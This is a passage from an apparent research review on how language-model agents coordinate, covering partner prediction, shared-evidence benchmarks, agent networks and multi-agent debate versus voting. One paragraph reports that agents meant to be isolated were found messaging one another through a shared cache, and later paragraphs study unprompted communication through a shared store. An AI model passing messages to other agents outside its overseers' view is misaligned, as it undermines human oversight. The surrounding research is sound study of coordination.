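In a household, agents have far more than three options and can often see what a partner is doing. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explicit prediction still helps in these conditions. Two language models, one controlling a robot and the other a simulated person, did chores such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. Each agent planned for itself, saw only its own field of view and could not send messages about its plans.

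The researchers switched three kinds of help on and off in every combination. With *partner observation*, an agent read a short description of what its partner was visibly doing whenever they were in the same room, such as walking or picking up an apple. With *knowledge exchange*, agents in the same room automatically pooled what they knew about where objects were and what state they were in. With *prediction*, the model had to write down its partner's next action before choosing its own. Four models completed 1,000 tasks in each of the eight conditions. The results for DeepSeek V3.2, which had the highest success rate, were:

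| Help received | Success without prediction | Success with prediction | Simulator steps without prediction | Simulator steps with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 75.2% | 3,857 | 5,486 |
| Knowledge exchange | 82.2% | 75.6% | 2,951 | 4,249 |
| Partner observation | 83.6% | 78.4% | 3,112 | 3,927 |
| Both | 82.4% | 80.0% | 2,794 | 3,551 |

Partner observation on its own reduced unnecessary rearranging of objects for all four models, in DeepSeek's case from 38% of actions to 28%. Knowledge exchange reduced repeated searches, which shortened tasks by 23% for DeepSeek and 25% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with almost no change in success.

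Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and available information, by 2 to 7 percentage points, even though the models mentioned their partners much more often in their reasoning. They also did less unnecessary rearranging in 11 of the 16 combinations, which suggests that they left more to each other. Szlatincsán and colleagues think that an agent sometimes skipped a job because it expected its partner to do it, leaving the job undone.

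The best model named the right type of action about 56% of the time when either the partner's current action or its next one counted as correct. But an agent that sees its partner walking can name that action without predicting anything. When only the next action counted, the best result was 35%. Even with complete knowledge of the house and its contents, the two Llama models named the wrong type of action more than half the time, and predicting the partner's actions still lowered their success.

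These results are compatible with those of Mu and colleagues. In the two-job example, an agent that acts on its prediction splits the work with its partner exactly as often as the prediction is right, while an agent that tosses a coin does so half the time. Prediction helps there because the partner follows a simple rule and there are only two possible actions. The average house in the other study had about 12 rooms and 56 pieces of furniture, and an agent could usually find something useful to do without knowing exactly what its partner would do next.

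The household study ran each condition only once, so small differences between two conditions may be due to chance, although chance is unlikely to explain a loss in 15 of 16 comparisons. The prediction prompt was also longer and described all the partner's possible actions, which may have caused some of the harm. Partner observation included the objects the partner could currently see, which may explain some of its benefit.

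More information did not always help. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, succeeded in 60.9% of tasks with no help, 54.3% with knowledge exchange and 62.3% with both knowledge exchange and partner observation. The pooled knowledge didn't show which agent each item came from, and the researchers suspect that the model could not tell when its partner had moved an object. If so, labelling each item with its source might fix the problem, but they did not test this.

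### Knowing what a partner is doing and acting on it

An agent can also be right about its partner but fail to act on what it knows, a form of failed coordination called unused information. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) call this the *belief-action gap*. They measure it as the share of decisions at which an agent has correctly identified what its partner is doing but chooses or continues something that doesn't complement it.

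Their agent tracks the partner with a small probabilistic program instead of a language model. It divides the partner's work into *skills*, tasks that take several steps, and keeps a probability that the partner is carrying out each one. After each visible action, it updates these probabilities as a Hanabi player would after a hint, by weighing how likely the action is under each skill.

Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that its partner is fetching onions and a 20% chance that it is fetching plates. The partner then steps towards the plates. It would do this 10% of the time if it were fetching onions and 60% of the time if it were fetching plates. The agent's probability that the partner is fetching plates therefore rises to 60%, and a second such step raises it to 90%.

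A language model uses this estimate to choose the agent's own skill. While the agent carries out that skill, the program checks whether the partner's latest actions were very unlikely under the old estimate. It must check before updating the probabilities, because the new estimate may already explain the surprising step. To avoid reacting to every odd movement, the program interrupts the skill only if the old estimate was stable and fairly confident and the agent has not just replanned. The language model then makes a new plan.

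Goel and colleagues tested the agent in Overcooked with unfamiliar partners and report that it sharply reduced the belief-action gap. Simpler methods, such as replanning at regular intervals, could get similar rewards, but only by replanning more than 100 times per game, at least ten times as often as the agent did. The agent's main advantage in these tests was fewer calls to the language model rather than higher scores. The researchers also found settings in which selective replanning helped little.

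### Learning from a partner's hidden states

When an agent writes out a prediction of what its partner is thinking, it usually commits to one account. *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an agent to represent its partner as a short series of vectors, which can in principle encode several possibilities at once.

During training, two copies of Qwen3-8B work together, and each step of the method uses the partner's private reasoning. The partner writes a reasoning trace, and the training program takes its hidden states at ten points: the beginning, the end and eight places between. The main agent sees only its own context and has to produce ten vectors $\hat{z}_k$ that point in the same directions as the partner's hidden states $z_k$. Training minimises

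$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \cos(\hat{z}_k, z_k)$$

There is no reward for playing well. When the agent later works with a partner, it cannot access that partner's trace or hidden states. It produces the ten vectors from its own context, then reasons and acts with them as additional input. This differs from systems that send hidden states from one model to another while they work.

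Training teaches the agent how a partner in a given situation tends to think, which helps it use what it can see. The vectors can't contain any information about the current partner beyond what the agent's context and training supply, so the method can also work with models that have incompatible hidden states.

| Agent in Overcooked | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 94.7 |
| With a prompt to consider its partner | 96.4 |
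| Trained to write out its partner's reasoning | 97.6 |
| With adaptive theory of mind | 98.9 |
| With ToM2Vec | 106.7 |
| Given its partner's actual next action and intention | 117.7 |

ToM2Vec closed about half the gap between the untrained agent and one with access to its partner's intentions. The version trained to write out the same kind of reasoning improved much less, so the benefit seems to depend on using vectors instead of text. Adaptive theory of mind also helped less here than in the symmetrical games where Mu and colleagues introduced it.

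The trained agent also did better with partners that were not used in its training. Paired with GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, it scored 17.3 points more than the untrained agent did. It raised the share of multi-party negotiations that ended in a deal from 62% to 71%. Its Hanabi score rose modestly, from 8.9 to 11.3 out of 25. Sivakumaran and colleagues trained only one fairly small model, so it is unclear how much a stronger one would gain.

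### Predicting behaviour and attributing beliefs

An agent can predict what a partner will do without representing what the partner believes. In the household study, knowledge exchange alone made Gemini 11 to 15 percentage points better at naming the type of its partner's current or next action. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the model may simply have predicted what it would do itself. This works well when both agents run on the same model and have the same information.

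The difference shows when the partner is mistaken. If the robot moves a cup from the table to the kitchen while the simulated person is in another room, the person will probably look for it on the table. To predict this, the robot must track both the person's outdated belief and the cup's real location. Psychologists use *false-belief tests* of this kind because a predictor that knows only the true state of the world gets the answer wrong.

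Several of these methods don't make that distinction. Goel and colleagues' program has no access to the partner's observations, so it interprets the partner's actions using those of its own agent. If the partner walks to an empty shelf because it doesn't know someone has cleared it, the program may infer that the partner is doing a different task. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent usually classified the simple planning program as order 0, but sometimes as order 2. Those two orders can lead to the same action, so a correct prediction doesn't show how the partner reasons. Szlatincsán and colleagues did not ask their models about beliefs, and they say their results concern behaviour rather than theory of mind.

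Failure at Cat & Dog is just as hard to interpret. Hayler and colleagues note that the model may be poor at inferring what its partner thinks, or may not recognise that the two have no shared convention.

Sivakumaran and colleagues tested beliefs more directly by asking their agent what its partner believed, wanted and would do next. The learned vectors improved its answers to all three types of question and also helped in false-belief tests. The vectors became less useful for predicting the partner's actual reasoning text when the researchers altered the context the agent produced them from, either by changing the kitchen layout or by giving the partner a hostile intention. This suggests that the vectors contain information about the particular situation and partner, not just general advice for playing well.

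## Groups of language models that each hold part of the evidence

An agent that can predict its partner's behaviour may still lack a fact that only the partner has. This can happen when developers split data among several agents because there is too much for one model to handle. The agents then have to exchange enough of their evidence to answer a question about the whole. Researchers can compare the group with a single model that has all the data, as in the tests with pairs of coding agents.

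### Splitting a computation

*SILO-BENCH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks with exact answers, such as finding the largest number in a list or sorting the list. A program generates random data and divides it equally among 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents. Each agent gets about the same amount of data whatever the size of the group, so larger groups face larger problems. The agents have no assigned roles and decide for themselves what to send, to whom and when. They work in rounds, and a message sent in one round arrives in the next. At the end, every agent must submit the complete answer.

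The tasks fall into three levels, with ten tasks each, according to how much communication *N* agents need.

| Level | Example | Best pattern | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Largest number | Every agent reports to one collector | In proportion to *N* |
| Neighbours | Running totals | Each agent passes a result to the next | In proportion to *N* |
| Reshuffling | Sorting | Any agent may need data from any other | Between *N* log *N* and *N*² |

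In the first example, an agent needs to share only one number, its own maximum. Sorting allows no such summary because every number appears in the sorted list, so all of an agent's data has to reach every other agent.

Each group consisted of copies of one of three open models from 2025. In each run, the agents could either message individual partners, broadcast to the whole group, or read and write shared files. Zhang and colleagues ran every combination of task, group size, channel and model once, 1,620 runs in total. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average success rate of 37%, GPT-OSS-120B 17% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8%. DeepSeek did best with broadcasts (40%) and worst with shared files (32%), while GPT-OSS did best with individual messages (20%) and worst with broadcasts (14%).

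DeepSeek's success rate fell steeply with both the size of the group and the level of the task:

| Level | 2 agents | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 85% | 72% | 69% | 66% | 38% | 41% |
| Neighbours | 62% | 55% | 28% | 30% | 17% | 14% |
| Reshuffling | 36% | 17% | 10% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Some of this decline is unrelated to coordination, as Zhang and colleagues showed by giving one copy of GPT-OSS all the data that a group would have shared.

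| Amount of data | Aggregation: one model / group | Neighbours: one model / group | Reshuffling: one model / group |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2 agents | 97% / 82% | 90% / 62% | 80% / 41% |
| For 10 agents | 77% / 51% | 73% / 22% | 60% / 9% |
| For 100 agents | 20% / 10% | 13% / 5% | 10% / 0% |

The single model also gets much worse as the data grow, a problem that splitting the data should solve, but the group did worse than the single model at every size and level. The size of the gap is uncertain because the group results in this comparison don't match the paper's other figures. The three results for two agents average 62%, while the same model's overall result for two agents is 34%. With the lower figure, the gap would be even larger.

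### Missing data or bad arithmetic

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents exchange information well but can't combine it. Their analysis of individual runs only partly supports this. Judging by the reported counts and percentages, it covered about 301 runs, of which 153 succeeded. That success rate is higher than any model's overall average, so the sample probably contains many of the easier cases. The researchers identified three kinds of failure, and a run could have more than one.

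| Failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent submitted before hearing from enough others | 112 | An agent in a group of 100 contacted 28 agents and submitted 208 instead of 114 |
| Agents submitted different answers | 90 | 100 agents calculated a checksum and gave 12 different results |
| An agent had all the data but got the wrong answer | 86 | An agent submitted 619 instead of 620 |

The most common failure was that an agent submitted its answer too early. Only faulty calculation shows that an agent had all the information and failed to combine it, and this seldom happened alone. Agents submitted too early, disagreed, or did both in 135 runs, including 67 in which they did both. If the researchers applied the labels only to failed runs, faulty calculation alone caused at most 13 of the 148 failures.

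An agent that stops early lacks information because it submits its answer without waiting for the remaining messages or asking for them, so better messages would not help. A program could prevent much of this by rejecting an answer until the agent has data from every member of the group. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that agents need a way to detect whether they have enough information. Telling agents to be careful may not be enough, since they checked their work in over 95% of runs, whether or not they succeeded.

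Zhang and colleagues also argue from partial scores, which give credit for nearly correct answers. On the aggregation tasks, DeepSeek's partial score was 88% and its success rate 62%, which they take as a sign that agents had almost all the information but could not combine it. But near misses would also be expected if some data were missing. In a group of 100, a total that leaves out one agent's numbers is only about 1% too low.

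The agents were better at finding a suitable pattern of communication. When 20 DeepSeek agents looked for the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to the same agent, although nobody had told them to pick a collector. When they computed running totals, they wrote mostly to their neighbours but also sent some unnecessary messages to others. Having a collector reduced success on the reshuffling tasks because one agent then had to process all the data.

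In larger groups, each agent contacted a smaller share of the others. In DeepSeek's groups, messages per ordered pair of agents fell from 2.8 with two agents to 0.14 with 100. This isn't a weakness for every task, although Zhang and colleagues see it as one. If all 100 agents report to a collector that replies to each of them, the exchange takes only 0.02 messages per pair.

### When the shared facts are misleading

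To study whether groups pool their evidence, psychologists use a type of problem called a *hidden profile*. The facts that every member has favour the wrong answer, and the facts that only one member has favour the right one.

Suppose three agents have to decide which of two recent changes, X or Y, broke a program. All three have the same two clues pointing to X, and each also has a different clue pointing to Y. The two changes are equally likely at first, and each clue independently doubles the odds of the change it points to. Each agent alone has two clues for X and one for Y, which gives odds of 2 to 1 for X. If the agents pool their clues, they have three for Y and two for X, which gives odds of 2 to 1 for Y.

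If the agents vote, they unanimously choose X. If they average their probabilities, the result is still 67% for X. If they treat their estimates as independent evidence and multiply the odds, they reach 8 to 1 for X, because they count the two shared clues three times. A perfect reasoner who knew how the clues were divided could work out each partner's private clue from that partner's 67% estimate.

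Discussion can also fail to bring out the private clues. Suppose each agent mentions one of its three clues, chosen at random. A given clue for X, which all three agents hold, has a 70% chance of being mentioned, while a given clue for Y, which only one agent holds, has a 33% chance. An agent can conclude that Y is more likely only if both of its partners mention their private clues, which happens one time in nine. Instructing the agents to report only what the others don't know would solve this problem if each agent could tell what the others know.

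As a control, researchers could give one model all five clues, as in Silo-Bench. But Silo-Bench's data are random and contain no misleading shared facts. When agents look for the largest number, most of them start with different answers, so they can tell that some of them lack data. In a hidden profile, agents agree from the start, so a group that does well on Silo-Bench may still fail there.

### How much agents have to tell each other

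Tests like these show how well particular models communicate, but not how much communication a task requires. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) derives requirements for three kinds of task. In its model, *w* agents each hold an equal share of an input of *N* items. Each agent is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, simplified so that each attention component reads from only one position at a time. At each step, an agent can write one token of reasoning or send one token to one or all of the others, and it can receive at most one token.

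This analysis measures communication by the number of times agents send something, time by the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence, and total work by the number of steps across all agents. Splitting the input can reduce total work by at most a constant factor, because a single agent could imitate all the others in turn. Splitting can save time, but only if the agents communicate more as their number grows. If a fixed amount of communication is enough for any number of agents, one agent alone could solve the task in a fixed number of steps.

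| Task | Communication | Time | Does splitting save time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: find the value stored under a given name | Constant | Constant | No |
| State tracking: follow a series of changes | Proportional to *w* | At most about *N*/*w* + log *w* | Yes |
| Lookup in *k* steps | Proportional to *k* | At most about *k* | Not in the worst case |

In a recall task, each agent searches its own part of the input for a given name, and the one that finds it sends the value. Splitting the input lets the group handle more text than fits into one model's context, but it saves no time, because a transformer can find an item in a long text in a fixed number of steps.

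Determining whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s is a simple case of state tracking. For a string of 1,024 bits, a single agent needs on the order of 1,024 steps. If 32 agents take 32 bits each, they can work in parallel and then combine their results in pairs until one result remains. This takes on the order of 32 steps plus five rounds of combining. Every agent except the one that gives the final answer must send a message, because flipping a single bit changes the answer, and the other agents could not detect a flipped bit in the data of an agent that sent nothing.

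Lookup in several steps is the least favourable case. For the question "Who is the boss of George's friend?", one agent might know that George's friend is Mary, and another that Mary's boss is Paula. The second agent can't tell which of its facts matters until it receives Mary's name, so adding agents doesn't reduce the number of steps. For the same reason, it can't prepare a short summary in advance. To be sure of including the right fact, it would have to send everything it knows about who works for whom.

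The proofs show that suitable transformers exist, but not that trained models behave this way. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, using programs that fixed what each agent sent and to which agents. In one test, the model had to find a single fact in documents of 10,000 to 100,000 words. When agents read one section each, they were right every time for 119 of 121 combinations of document length and position of the fact. A majority vote among copies that each read the whole document was right every time for 107 of them. On the odd-or-even task, splitting the input also gave better results than voting. The same was usually true for questions that needed several lookups, especially those with more steps.

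The benefit of splitting text among agents depends on its length. In recall tests using lists of names and values, reported in an earlier version of the paper (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025), voting did as well as splitting on the shorter lists, and sometimes better. The researchers suggest that when a list is split, agents without the requested item may invent an answer.

Splitting helped in these tests but hurt in Silo-Bench. One likely reason is that a program organised the communication in these tests, so the agents didn't have to design a protocol or decide when they had enough information. The models and most of the tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

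### Networks of up to 100 agents

Agents in a large network may not be able to contact everyone, so they may have to agree on a method through intermediaries. In *AGENTSNET*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) placed copies of a model in networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents. Each agent knew the size of the network and the names of its neighbours, and could exchange messages only with those neighbours. After a fixed number of rounds, the agents gave their answers without further discussion. A run succeeded only if all the answers were compatible.

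| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose the same value, 0 or 1 | 99% | 100% | 85% |
| Elect exactly one leader | 89% | 96% | 56% |
| Form pairs until no two unpaired agents are neighbours | 75% | 55% | 20% |
| Choose groups so that no neighbours share one | 62% | 58% | 20% |
| Choose coordinators so that every link has one at an end, with none to spare | 73% | 40% | 7% |

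The first task is the easiest, partly because copies of a model may share a default answer. A shared default doesn't help in the other tasks, just as it doesn't help in the games that reward different choices.

Success generally fell as the networks grew from 4 to 16 agents. Grötschla and colleagues tested larger networks only with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and cheaper model, and its success rate on all five tasks dropped to nearly zero with 100 agents. Part of this drop occurs because a run succeeds only if every agent gives a suitable answer. If each agent independently does so 97% of the time, a network of 4 agents would succeed in 89% of runs, one of 16 in 61%, and one of 100 in 5%.

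In transcripts from four of the models, communication between agents failed in several ways. Some agents settled on a strategy in their private reasoning and followed it without telling their neighbours. Others agreed on a joint strategy when too few rounds remained to carry it out. Agents also tended to accept what their neighbours told them, including false statements about the network. This trust usually helped, but it let one agent's mistake affect others. Some agents also noticed that two of their neighbours had chosen the same group and helped them resolve the conflict.

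### Removing messages, memory or reasoning

Evidence can also keep changing while the agents work. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a simulated survival world where agents explore, mine, trade, make tools and fight. Each agent sees only the area around it and basic information about its teammates, such as their health and the resources they have requested. Some jobs require several agents to act at the same moment. In others, one agent starts the job and another must finish it shortly afterwards. The jobs that need partners change from game to game, so the agents can't rely on a memorised routine.

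By default, an agent can broadcast messages, keep private notes and see its last eight observations and actions. Tessera and colleagues removed some of these aids to measure how much each contributed. Communication had the largest effect on coordination. Memory and reasoning helped when agents used them to maintain multi-step plans.

The researchers scored ordinary progress and coordinated achievements separately, each as a percentage of the maximum. At the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 scored 11.8% for ordinary progress but 4.2% for coordination. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.8% for ordinary progress and 17.5% for coordination, matching the coordination score of agents trained by reinforcement learning for a billion steps. So a model that performs well alone doesn't necessarily work well with copies of itself. In initial tests, teams that mixed models made more ordinary progress than teams of identical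 models but coordinated less.

All these scores are low. The 13 models averaged about 6% of the maximum overall at the hardest setting. In a single trial, three of the researchers playing as a team reached 22% after 455 of the game's 10,000 steps. Agents also needed to know which jobs required a partner. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.7% for coordination when given only the basic game's rules, and 8.8% when also given the rules for joint jobs and cues about particular targets.

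### Agents that don't know they have a partner

In all these experiments, the agents knew they belonged to a group. Agents may also exchange information without being told that others are present. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that many supposedly isolated agents had been messaging one another through a shared cache. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied a much simpler version of this situation in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*.

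Four copies of a model ran at a time. Two had to solve halves of the same problem. For example, one had to add the digits of 659838, which gives 39, and the other had to add the digits of 861298, which gives 34. Each then had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. The other two agents had separate problems that they could solve alone. All four could save and read values in a store that their instructions described as part of their own workspace. Nothing mentioned other agents, but the instructions included the clause "check your workspace again before submitting".

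The table shows how often at least one of the two linked agents saved something, how often any of the four read another's entry, and how often both linked agents gave the right answer. Each count is out of the valid runs.

| Model | Valid runs | Saved a value | Read another's entry | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 49 | 34 | 26 | 12 |
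| GPT-5 nano | 49 | 49 | 45 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96 | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Models that failed mostly lacked information because their partner had saved nothing. When an agent listed the store's contents and found another agent's entry, it read the entry in 493 of 501 runs across the original experiment and a replication. In a further test, the researchers put both intermediate results in the store before the agents started. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 then succeeded in 48 to 50 of 50 runs, so they could use a partner's result when there was one. Coding agents in the study by Mediratta and colleagues had the opposite problem, since their partners wrote to them but they often didn't read the messages.

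When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed the clause about checking the workspace, the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50, and the replication gave exactly the same result. All the linked agents looked at the store at the start, when it was still empty. Nearly all the agents with the clause looked again after their partner had saved its result, but none did without it, and they saved their own results less often. An ordinary instruction about good working habits can therefore determine whether agents exchange information, even if its author never considered that possibility.

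The experiment doesn't show that the agents meant to communicate. When the researchers secretly gave each agent a private store, joint success fell to zero, but GPT-6 Astra's linked agents still saved their results in every run, apparently as notes for themselves. In the original experiment, 381 linked agents read another agent's entry, but only 21 of them referred to anyone else in their recorded reasoning, and none of those 21 ran on GPT-6 Astra. The task also supplied a naming convention by calling the two halves C_A and C_B. Agents usually saved their results under those names, so a partner that needed C_A knew what to look for.

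Each agent had to reply with one action in JSON, a standard data format, and the program that interpreted the replies affected the results. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description and at first rejected any reply with text outside the JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote a sentence before the JSON, and all 50 of its runs were invalid. Of its 309 rejected replies, 308 would have passed if the program had ignored the extra text. With a more tolerant program and the original instructions, all 50 runs were valid, and agents read one another's entries in every run.

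GPT-5.4 caused a different problem. When the second researcher reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, it often put several actions into one reply, and 49 of 50 runs were lost. The same model never did this through the service used in the original experiment. GPT-5.4 mini showed the same difference between services, which distorted its results as well as reducing their number. In one set of its runs, half of the rejected replies began with an instruction to save a value, so the program was removing many of the agents that were about to leave one for a partner to find.

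## Debating models: exchanging answers or exchanging reasoning

In multi-agent debate, all agents have the same question and evidence, so each could answer alone and the group could take the most common answer. Debate is worth the extra computation only if agents that read one another's reasoning do better than such a vote.

### The procedure and its baseline

Many studies use a procedure that Yilun Du and colleagues published in 2023, which *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes. Several agents first answer a question independently and explain their reasoning. Each then receives the question again with its own response and the others' responses, and is asked to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer. After a fixed number of rounds, the majority answer becomes the group's answer. Du and colleagues reported that this improved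 accuracy on several reasoning tests.

Debate uses far more text than a single answer, however. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many independent answers one could buy with the same number of tokens. If *K* agents take part in *T* rounds, counting the first, and read one another's latest responses in each later round, the number is

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

Here *r* is the fraction of the tokens in an independent answer, prompt included, that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, two rounds and $r = 1/2$, the debate uses as many tokens as 20 independent answers, so it has to outperform a vote among 20 to be the better use of those tokens.

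Debate often doesn't beat a vote among five agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports figures from *Debate or Vote*, a 2025 paper by Choi, Zhu and Li, for 14 combinations of model and test. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote among five agents was right 74.7% of the time, and the same five agents were right 71.5% of the time after a debate. The votes were the debaters' own first answers, so the discussion lowered the group's accuracy by about three points. Comparing the debate only with a single answer would have shown a gain of more than four points.

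Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also models when a round of debate lowers accuracy. Suppose a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a* and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the agents start out right, the share changes by

$$(1-p)a - pb$$

which is negative when $p > a/(a+b)$. If debate corrects 20% of wrong agents and misleads 10% of right ones, the threshold is two thirds. A group that starts at 50% rises to 55%, but one that starts at 80% falls to 76%. Agents can therefore be twice as likely to accept a correction as to adopt an error and still do worse after talking, simply because more of them had something to lose.

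### Accuracy before and after debate

Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups of three agents, built from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. The agents saw one another's answers and reasoning for two rounds. The baseline was a vote among their first answers. Six of the groups had these results, in per cent:

| Group | CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | MMLU (academic subjects) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
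|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

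Debate lowered accuracy on CommonSenseQA for all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. It raised accuracy for three groups on MMLU and six on GSM8K. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance, but a drop in all ten groups suggests a real effect on CommonSenseQA.

The type of question may explain part of the difference. One CommonSenseQA question is about what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out" and "falling apart". An agent can write a plausible case for either, and its partners have nothing to check it against, whereas they can check the answer to a school mathematics problem by redoing the calculation.

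### Varying what the agents see

Agents in a debate also get to reconsider the question, which could change their answers even if they read nothing new. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from the influence of peers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On the roughly 1,000 questions where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions, each time starting from its original answer: seeing nothing from its peers, seeing only their answers, or seeing their answers and reasoning.

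| What the agent saw before answering again | Individual accuracy on disputed questions | Majority vote on all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second answer | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Nothing from its peers | 42.2% | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.4% | 7,019 |

When agents rethought the disputed questions without seeing anything from their peers, they changed 37% of their answers. Reading the others' reasoning made individual agents more accurate than rethinking alone did, but it didn't improve the majority vote. Compared with rethinking alone, it corrected 107 majority answers and made 107 others wrong. Individual gains can leave the vote unchanged because a group with five right answers scores no better than a group with three.

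In 487 cases, an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only its peers' answers, but switched to a peer's answer after reading their reasoning. These switches corrected errors no more often than they introduced them. The agent went from a wrong answer to the right one in 146 cases, from the right answer to a wrong one in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175.

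This experiment varies little besides what agents share, but sharing reasoning also makes the prompt much longer, and Hao and colleagues found that text which merely looks like reasoning can influence GPT-4o. In a separate test, they chose questions on which the model had seemed easy to mislead and gave it a peer's wrong answer. It adopted the answer 65% of the time when the peer only asserted it, and 78% when the peer added generic text that did not help solve the problem. A better version of the main experiment would add equally long, irrelevant text to the answers-only condition. It would also need more than one round and a mixture of models, since five copies of one model probably have little new information to exchange.

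### When reasoning helps

A vote ignores a right answer that only a minority holds. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the share of such questions *recoverable headroom*. Let *V* be the share of questions on which the first vote is right, *H* the share on which it is wrong but at least one agent is right, and *N* the share on which no agent is right. Debate changes the group's accuracy by

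$$H \cdot R + N \cdot I - V \cdot L$$

where *R* and *I* are the fractions of the second and third kinds of question that the debate gets right, and *L* is the fraction of the first kind that it gets wrong. Suppose a vote is right on 75 questions out of 100, a minority has the answer on 10, and nobody has it on 15. If the debate recovers four of the 10, finds one of the 15 and spoils five of the 75, the group ends up where it started.

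Zhao and colleagues tried to give debate more room to improve on the vote by using more varied agents. They made many versions of one model by slightly changing its weights at random, then selected four that complemented one another. In one group, at least one agent was initially right on 84% of 300 questions, while the vote was right on 72%. After five rounds of debate, the vote was right on 76%, and no agent was right on the rest. The group adopted some correct answers that only a minority had given at first, but lost the others as the agents came to agree.

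Their results for debate are more favourable than those of Hao and colleagues. With Qwen3-4B, four ordinary agents that debated for three rounds averaged 74.8% accuracy across eight question sets, against 71.6% for a vote among 20 answers. With OLMo-3-7B, the figures were 60.1% and 58.2%. But 2.5 points of Qwen's 3.2-point gain came from one set of 60 moral questions, on which accuracy rose from 30% to 50%.

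Those figures come from a plain vote after the debate. In other tests, a model acting as judge made the final decision after the vote. Because a judge might raise accuracy without any debate, Zhao and colleagues applied this step separately to the answers from each round. Accuracy was 76.5% with the first answers and 78.5% with the answers after three rounds of debate. Debate added two points, although agents that spent three rounds rethinking alone might have gained as much.

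A further test better isolates the content of the reasoning. The researchers took right and wrong explanations from saved debates, removed every mention of an answer, and matched each pair in length. On both benchmarks, both models favoured the right answer more after reading the right explanation. The average difference in log-odds ranged from 2.0 to 5.5 (a difference of 2.0 multiplies the odds by about seven). Models can therefore get something from a partner's reasoning that its answer doesn't give them, such as a missing step or a reason to doubt their own. The test doesn't establish that they get enough of it in an ordinary debate to beat a vote.

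The largest gains come from logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used puzzles in which each player is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies or a spy who may do either, and the agents have to work out each player's role from the players' statements. Teams of three models, mostly of different types, proposed solutions and then discussed the players one at a time. The agents saw one another's arguments and, after the discussion, could revise the role they had assigned to each player.

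| Players in the puzzle | Solved by a vote before debate | Solved after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 69% |
| 6 | 6% | 47% |
| 8 | 3% | 36% |

These puzzles suit debate because a solution, like the factors of 8,051, is hard to find but easy to check. However, the procedure also made the agents work through the puzzle one player at a time, and Wu and colleagues compared the results with the agents' first answers, not with the answers of agents that worked this way without debating. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra thinking rather than the debate.

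### When reasoning misleads

Agents' openness to reasons also makes them vulnerable to bad ones. In the test where a peer gave wrong answers, Hao and colleagues also tried plausible explanations that GPT-5.4 had written specifically for each question.

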